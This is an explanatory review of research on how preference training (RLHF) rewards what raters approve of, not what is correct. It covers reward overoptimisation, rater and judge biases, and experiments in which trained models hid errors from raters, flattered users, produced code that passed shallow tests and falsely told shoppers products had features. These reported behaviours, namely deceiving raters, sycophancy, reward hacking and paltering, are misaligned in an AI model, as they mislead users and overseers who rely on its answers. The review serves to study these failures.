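In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a rating becomes a training target. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised a language model to score well on these smaller models. They could then score every answer with the large model, which they called the gold standard.

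They tried reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods raised the gold score at first and later lowered it. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed the curve

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to the starting model's score at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to $n$ = 60,000, a drift of about 10 nats.

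Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing drift had the same effect as stopping training early and did not produce a better model at any given amount of drift, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because training produced answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. Independent bell-shaped noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall, because with that noise the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of the reward model's score, just as merit keeps rising in the table.

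Later researchers have found similar curves in other settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the true objective rose and then fell in a wide range of environments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports overoptimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

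More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-standard experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of this law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that gain by only about 40%. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the verdicts. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve, much like the example of the 16 texts. They also calculate that the drift a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a model that drifts further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

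Whether a penalty on drift is enough depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of merit and extreme ones are very rare, loosening the penalty can raise merit without limit, provided that merit itself has no upper limit. If extreme errors are more common, a model can get an enormous average reward from a few wildly overrated answers, while hardly drifting and giving answers that are on average no better than before. Skewness helps O'Connor's advertisers because they can look for the rare outstanding commercial, but when the errors are skewed, a search for high ratings may find a badly overrated answer instead.

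Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and neither seemed to make extreme errors often. But the favourable result depends on the assumption of independence, which they say appears to be false in practice.

Another possible protection is to average the scores of several reward models or AI judges. This works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. With $J$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

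$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent judges. A panel with that correlation can't provide more information than two independent judges, no matter how large it is.

Agreement among the judges doesn't guarantee that their scores are accurate either. Suppose they all give an extra point for a confident tone. Their scores would be the same if confident answers were one point better, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that a developer needs some outside measure of quality. The advertising agencies' PACT statement had similarly asked for evidence that a test was valid as well as reliable.

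### Raters who see only part of what matters

The gold-standard experiments leave out mistakes by the raters themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention raters who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a theory of one common cause of such mistakes, which is that raters do not see everything the system did.

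In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever of two attempts seems better given that belief. Ordinary preference training then maximises how good the work looks. We can write this as

$$\text{how good it looks} = \text{how good it is} + O - U$$

where $O$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work and $U$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

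Suppose the system that looks best to the rater is not the one that is best. It looks better than the best system but is worse, so its $O - U$ must be larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more (a larger $O$), underestimate it less (a smaller $U$), or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the system spends effort on making a good impression at the expense of the task. They prove that at least one of these must occur, assuming that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

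In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained the terms to Filan with examples from being told to clean the house as a child. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is an example of deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that parents trying to watch television can see the child is cleaning.

In the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it and hid the failure. A rater who rarely suspects concealment will give better ratings to an assistant that hides its errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant did nothing.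 The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. The assistant can learn both behaviors through trial and error, without intending to deceive anyone.

Modelling what raters believe and correcting for it might help. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, giving the training method exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. The method found the best behaviour in three simulations, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the ratings contained no information about how much the rater would mind.

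Readers often can't tell whether a chatbot checked a figure that it attributes to a reliable source. Training will encourage unsupported assurances if raters are too trusting, and may produce needlessly long accounts of checking if they are suspicious.

### Agreement with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), applies the covariance result to one trait, agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. They show that a little training makes such agreement more common if answers that agree have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. With more training, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter more than the averages.

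The difference in reward comes from the raters. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, Shapira and colleagues take the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, divide it by the share who prefer the correcting one, and take the logarithm to get the log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the ratings, the average of these log-odds determines which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

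This differs from counting which side wins more often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so a very small amount of training makes agreement rarer. But training soon eliminates the absurd answer and keeps the nine popular ones. At a pressure of $s = 1$, the odds of an agreeing answer are 35% higher than at the start. A developer who stopped after the first small step would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

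The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So preference training does not always increase sycophancy, and it can reduce it where the reward model gives good corrections higher scores.

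Balancing the political or factual content of the prompts would not remove the bias, because raters may favour agreement with whatever the user believes. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons, because that person shares the misconception. They do not test this in the paper.

One proposed remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. This provably changes the trained model as little as possible. However, it requires a program that can recognise agreement, including implied agreement, and the model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too. The theory also assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation.

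### How rating an answer differs from rating an advertisement

There are good reasons to expect a higher correlation for AI answers than the 0.25 in the example, which is not an estimate for them. Raters usually compare two answers to the same question, one of which may be plainly wrong, and they can often check the answers, like the programmer and the pharmacist in the earlier examples. No one is asking them to buy anything, so they also have less reason to resist what they read than a viewer judging a sales pitch.

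If the correlation between ratings and merit were 0.7, the higher-rated of two answers would be the better one 75% of the time, and the highest-rated of 16 would have 1.24 standard deviations more merit than average. Training on such ratings would help a lot, at least until the model began producing answers for which the correlation no longer held.

Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes. If answers have become too long, raters can mark the long ones down, and the next reward model will learn from that. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total drift into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to the logarithm of $k$. New ratings correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters want, but not the raters' own mistakes. If raters like flattery throughout, they will reward it in every round.

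Advertisers have an advantage over developers because they eventually see sales figures. These are hard to interpret, but advertisers will eventually question a campaign that people liked but that sold nothing. A user who believes a wrong answer, however, may rate it highly and never discover the mistake.

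## What people reward when they rate AI answers

Training on human ratings makes a model produce more of whatever raters consistently reward, so it matters how often they choose the better answer and what attracts them when they don't.

### How often raters choose the better answer

People judge code fairly well when they can run it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a website where users ask two models for a program, try both results and vote. Two programmers with more than five years' experience later ran the code from 470 of these sessions and voted themselves. They agreed with the users 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). Anyone who runs a program will notice if it crashes, but two people can still agree on a program that looks good and contains a hidden bug.

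Agreement seems to be lower when there is no code to run. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 12,000 user votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time.

Neither comparison measured correctness separately. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) did, in a small experiment where eight people compared pairs of answers with the relevant background material available. In 41 of the 57 pairs where they preferred one answer (72%), they chose the one that a language model had scored as more correct. They rated the answers in another 39 pairs equally good, and counting half of those pairs as choices for the more correct answer lowers the figure to 63%. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, these percentages correspond to correlations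 between ratings and merit of about 0.64 and 0.40, both higher than the 0.25 in the invented example. People without the background material would probably choose the more correct answer less often.

Experts who vote on answers to scientific questions also tend to agree with colleagues in their field and with their own earlier votes, according to *SciArena* (2025). This makes the votes reliable, but not necessarily valid.

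AI judges now supply much of the feedback. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that they agree with people around 70% of the time on questions without a single right answer. One of the three judges in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the answer shown second more than 60% of the time.

Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that most raters share do not. Researchers have looked for shared mistakes in how raters respond to several traits of the answers.

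### Length

People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest difference, too small to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by length alone.

Concern about length goes back to *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They found that people had preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a collection of human judgements on long answers to general questions. They then trained a reward model on these judgements and had it score sets of eight answers to the same question. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length.

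Part of this difference arises because one person's choice between two answers contains a lot of random variation, while a reward model predicts what people choose on average. Any taste people share will therefore correlate more strongly with the model's scores than with single choices. On the same bell-curve assumptions, 55.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.18 between length and people's ratings. The reward model predicted 61.5% of people's choices, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. If it had given length the same weight as people did, its scores would have had a correlation with length of about 0.5 (0.18/0.35). So the reward model did exaggerate people's taste for long answers, but by less than it appears from the raw figures. This estimate is rough because the model scored different answers from the ones people had compared.

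Singhal and colleagues looked for the source of the exaggeration by tracking how confident the reward model was about each pair during training. The model learned very little from most pairs. When it was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, even on pairs it got wrong. Length is much easier to detect than correctness, and a few pairs in which the longer answer was clearly better may have been enough for the model to learn to rely on length.

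Newer reward models depend less on length. *PIKA* (2025) used one to choose the best of five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model tested, but some developers had overcorrected. Some of the models trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers gave short wrong answers higher scores than correct ones.

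AI judges still favour length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI rankings of medical answers, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, and 3.00 places higher in six-turn conversations. Longer medical answers may also be more complete, so this preference may not all be bias.

Length bias is hard to remove without also removing a real preference, because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of correcting for length made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall. The models' failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also warns that a reward model usually relies on several superficial traits at once, so correcting for one can shift training pressure to the others.

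### Lists, jargon and vagueness

In ordinary answers, superficial traits are mixed with real differences in quality. To separate them, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite each answer to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote the result to remove the trait, so that it had rewritten both versions. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the team compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

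The reward models learned their preference for lists from people. In the human choices they learned from, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. This preference may be reasonable for a recipe, but a list can break up an argument that needs connected sentences.

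For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, so a coin toss would have predicted the majority's choices better. Across all five traits, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Noise in people's choices cannot explain the difference in sign.

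The reward models may have learned to favour jargon from their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because answers with technical terms often contain more expert knowledge. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues added only jargon to an answer, people usually did not prefer the new version. The reward models had apparently learned to reward the jargon itself. The team then retrained them with extra examples in which the answer with an added trait, such as jargon or vagueness, was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, which also suggests that these biases came mainly from training.

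Raters don't always prefer a friendly, human tone either. *HumT DumT* (2025) analyzed several collections of ratings and found that the language of preferred answers was about 4% less human-like on average, though greetings were an exception.

### Confidence

People find fewer errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer prompts in different tones, including cautious and assertive ones. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, another rated their assertiveness, and a third marked their errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table compares the percentage of answers in which the crowdworkers found a factual error with the percentage in which the researchers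 did, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in them. Even if everything they marked was a real error, they caught only about a tenth of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half in cautious ones. The researchers' percentages match 6 of 48, 12 of 59 and 14 of 57 answers, so the real error rates may not have differed much. But in assertive answers, the gap between the error rate crowdworkers found (2.2%) and the one the researchers found (24.6%) is too large to be due to chance. The researchers admit that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

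Answers that people rated as more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since people may describe an answer as assertive because they think it is good. The cautious instruction also made models refuse 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, refusing lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did.

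First impressions seem to affect even how people judge errors. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them, even though a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question.

This experiment used no reward model, so the bias came from people. Whether people reward a confident tone for its own sake is less clear. The same study found a correlation of 0.53 between complex language and rated quality, but Bharadwaj and colleagues later found that people did not usually favour jargon when nothing else changed. Their rewriting method could also test the effect of a confident tone.

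### Agreement with the user

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so a preference for answers that agree isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three collections of human choices on how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check against human labels, the model's grades matched on whether agreement was inappropriate about 92% of the time.

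Each collection used different raters. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compared answers from two models. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries to study how people's values differ. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

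| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or about relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or about relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people have only a weak preference for agreement, and much of it is for agreement with users who are right. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Visitors there vote on answers to their own questions, which fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that the bias is worse when the person who asked also does the rating. But the collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions. The +23.4 may also be imprecise, because a category needed only 100 comparisons to be included, and a sample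 that small would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

The effect of higher stakes also differed between the two datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 points when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

These results narrow an influential earlier finding. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people rewarded truthfulness too. The analysis did not separate users who were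 right from users who were wrong, so some of the reward for matching their views may have been deserved.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a plain correction of each. For each misconception, a language model wrote a correction with an explanation, along with 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception. A reward model chose the most convincing of the agreeing answers. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this answer above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

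Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They had no internet access. They were also not the people who supposedly held the false belief, so a correction should have been easier for them to accept. Since they never saw the plain corrections, the 95% doesn't show whether the reward model had learned a human dislike of blunt answers or exaggerated it.

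The bias toward obvious flattery seems to be mostly in AI judges. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose similarly. The AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore reward flattery more.

### Advice that people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both how people rated an AI's advice and how the advice affected them, as the anti-drug campaign's copy tests did with ads. The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

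In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers of the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an answer that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove. All participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and how good the answers were. The table shows how much approval changed these ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

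| Experiment | Rated quality | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as from a person or an AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher, although they were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship after reading them. They also trusted the approving model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports another experiment in which people also trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

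The preference for approval was modest. The margins of error in the live-chat experiment imply that quality ratings varied by about 1.4 points from person to person. So if we picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had received approval would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. This is a small advantage in a single comparison, but training can magnify it.

In the experiment with labels, all the answers came from AI systems, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written theirs. This raised the rated quality by 0.64 points, as much as approval had in the experiment on tone, but had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A warm tone had no significant effect on any of these three measures. So a label can make an answer more appealing without making it more influential, and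 people who think less of AI advice may be just as susceptible to it.

These experiments compare texts with different content, so they avoid the mistake of inferring which message works from differences between readers. But they had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Approval may have made people less willing to apologise, or disapproval may have made them more willing, and we can't tell which from this design. The only outcomes were intentions and a letter, both measured straight after one conversation, so nobody knows whether fewer people went on to repair the relationship.

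Whether the approving answers were bad advice depends on who was in the wrong. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers provided an imperfect standard for judging this. In the live chats, only the participant gave an account of the conflict, and some participants may have been right. For them, becoming more confident and less willing to apologise could have been a reasonable response to good advice.

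Such cases may not be rare. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed what the writer had done 51% of the time. On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than people did.

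## Experiments that train models on approval

Raters' preferences show what training might reward, but not what a model would learn from it. To learn that, researchers have to train a model on approval and check its answers against a known standard of correctness, ideally while new raters judge the same answers. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, the model has become more convincing without becoming more useful.

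The best-known experiment of this kind seemed to show that, but it had serious faults, and researchers disagree about how much of its result still holds.

### Long stories and short programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems, and an average of 34 tests determined whether each program was correct.

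The team tried two reward models for the stories, one trained on visitors' votes in Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than real correctness did (0.49).

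The team then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers about stories and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They judged whether each answer was right rather than whether they liked it, so comparing their verdicts on the two models' answers measures how training affected people's beliefs.

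| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. Evaluators can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so we can work out roughly which answers received the extra approval. If correctness stayed exactly the same, practically all of the extra approval in the programming task went to wrong programs. In the second story experiment, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per 100 answers.

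The evaluators do not seem to have become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Most of them made more mistakes after the model was trained (76% and 71% in the two story experiments, and 90% in programming). But with only ten evaluators, the programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

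Judging the stories was very hard even before the language model was trained. The evaluators had three minutes, and most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 4,000 words. The evaluators' verdicts were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the language model was trained with the second reward model, they were wrong more than half the time.

When Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations, they found that both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible. The trained model was also less likely than the original to begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8%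 of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout let the evaluator find the mistake easily.

The team also trained models directly on correctness, using the answer key for the stories and all the tests for the programs. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Training did not reward the story model for good explanations, so its explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. A model can therefore become more accurate without people noticing, and a developer who relied on their approval might discard the better model.

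Finally, the team tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025. It later appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper.

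The reward models for the story task were not given the stories. They received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could judge whether an argument sounded right but could not check it against the story. A table in the original paper's appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model that wrote the answers, which was given part of the story. A reader could therefore hardly have spotted the problem from the table.

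The answering model also received too little text, because the code cut its input to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of a typical story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model that answered correctly whenever the shortened text was sufficient, and guessed otherwise, would be right only 56% or 57% of the time. Before training, the model was already right about 52% of the time, so training had little room to improve it, however good the reward.

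The critics ran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models had settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen's team had released chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that always gives the same letter can learn to write better arguments for it but can't become more accurate.

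Next, they showed the whole story to both models. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could read longer texts. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training.

To test how much the stories mattered, the critics kept the newer model and instructions but hid and shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the stories. But accuracy did not fall during training, and the critics concluded that the newer model and instructions had been enough to stop reward hacking, the exploitation of mistakes in the reward. This conclusion is weaker than the first because they counted a run as reward hacking only if reward rose while accuracy fell, and accuracy that starts near chance has little room to fall. A model could stay at chance and still learn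 to argue more convincingly, which is roughly what Wen's team had reported. Only human evaluators could show whether this had happened, and the critics did not have the money or time to repeat every part of the original study.

They reran one of the three experiments and none of the human evaluations, so their more accurate model may also have become more convincing when it was wrong. Even so, its users would probably be better off, because there would be fewer wrong answers for them to accept. Someone who believed everything it said would be wrong 28% of the time, less often than the evaluators in the original experiment were before or after training.

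Wen's team replied that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long text for every answer either. They added that popular training software often shortens long inputs. The point about time is reasonable, and hiding the story from the reward model is an extreme version of the problem Lang and colleagues studied, in which raters see only part of what matters. But the team's own evaluators could at least search the story for three minutes, and it is hard to see why a developer would train a model to answer questions about a text while hiding most of the text from it. The paper's description of its methods as "standard, innocuous practices" was misleading for the story task.

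The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward was very shallow, however. The team rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, evaluators checked programs with a few simple tests, and the model learned to pass tests of this kind. The experiment shows what happens when a developer rewards a model for passing the same quick check that users rely on. It provides less evidence about developers who use a full set of tests.

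Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly the incentive operates in ordinary training with paid raters. Other researchers still cite the experiment as having shown the effect.

### A shop assistant that learned to say yes

An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the main fault of the story task, because the model had all the available information and only the user lacked it. The model helped shoppers choose among three products in a simulated online shop. It could see a table of the products' features, while the shopper could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature, such as a certain type of screen.

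The researchers varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the entry blank. A shopper is happiest to hear that the cheapest product has the feature, so honesty and immediate satisfaction conflict in the second and third cases. The table below shows how often the assistant, built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, said that the product had the feature, before and after training on user satisfaction.

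| What the assistant's table showed | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the table supported 73% of the assistant's yes answers. After training, it supported only 39%, little better than the 33% for an assistant that said yes to everything, since the three cases were equally common in the test. More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase. An older Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters changed similarly.

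The word in the title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to contradict it, while someone who doesn't care about the truth may say something true or false by accident. To measure this indifference, the researchers compared what a model asserts with what it seems to believe. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief $p$. They then recorded whether it asserted the statement to the user ($y = 1$) or denied it ($y = 0$), and calculated

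$$\text{index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and assertion. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose correlation is close to −1. A model whose assertions have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that each product in one half of a set has a feature, and 10% sure for each product in the other half. If it says yes for every product in the first half and no for every product in the second, the index is 0. If it says yes for 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, the correlation between its confidence and its answers drops to 0.25 and the index rises to 0.75. The model still says yes more often when it thinks the feature is likely, but a yes is much less informative.

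Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew, not confused about the products. The probability of an answer to a multiple-choice question is only a rough measure of belief, but we hardly need it here because the correct information was in the assistant's own table.

The odds of a false yes rose about 16-fold when the table showed that the feature was missing. When the table had no information, the odds of an unfounded yes rose about 21-fold, a significantly larger increase. The assistant was thus more easily trained to make up an answer than to contradict the one in the table.

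Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading speech:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds nothing, such as praising a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Weasel words avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering uses true statements to mislead, such as describing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident statements with no evidence behind them.

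All four became more common in the shop, with increases ranging from 26.8% for weasel words to 57.8% for paltering. On two sets of questions outside the shop, the increases were only about 4% to 10%. Much of what the model learned was specific to selling these products, but some of it carried over to other subjects, including politics.

The researchers also estimated how much each habit harmed the shoppers' choices. Empty rhetoric made no measurable difference. Paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful before training, but afterwards the harm from paltering nearly doubled while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same. This is only a correlation between habits and choices, but it fits the idea that the most damaging sales talk can be literally true, in which case a developer who checked each sentence for factual errors would miss it.

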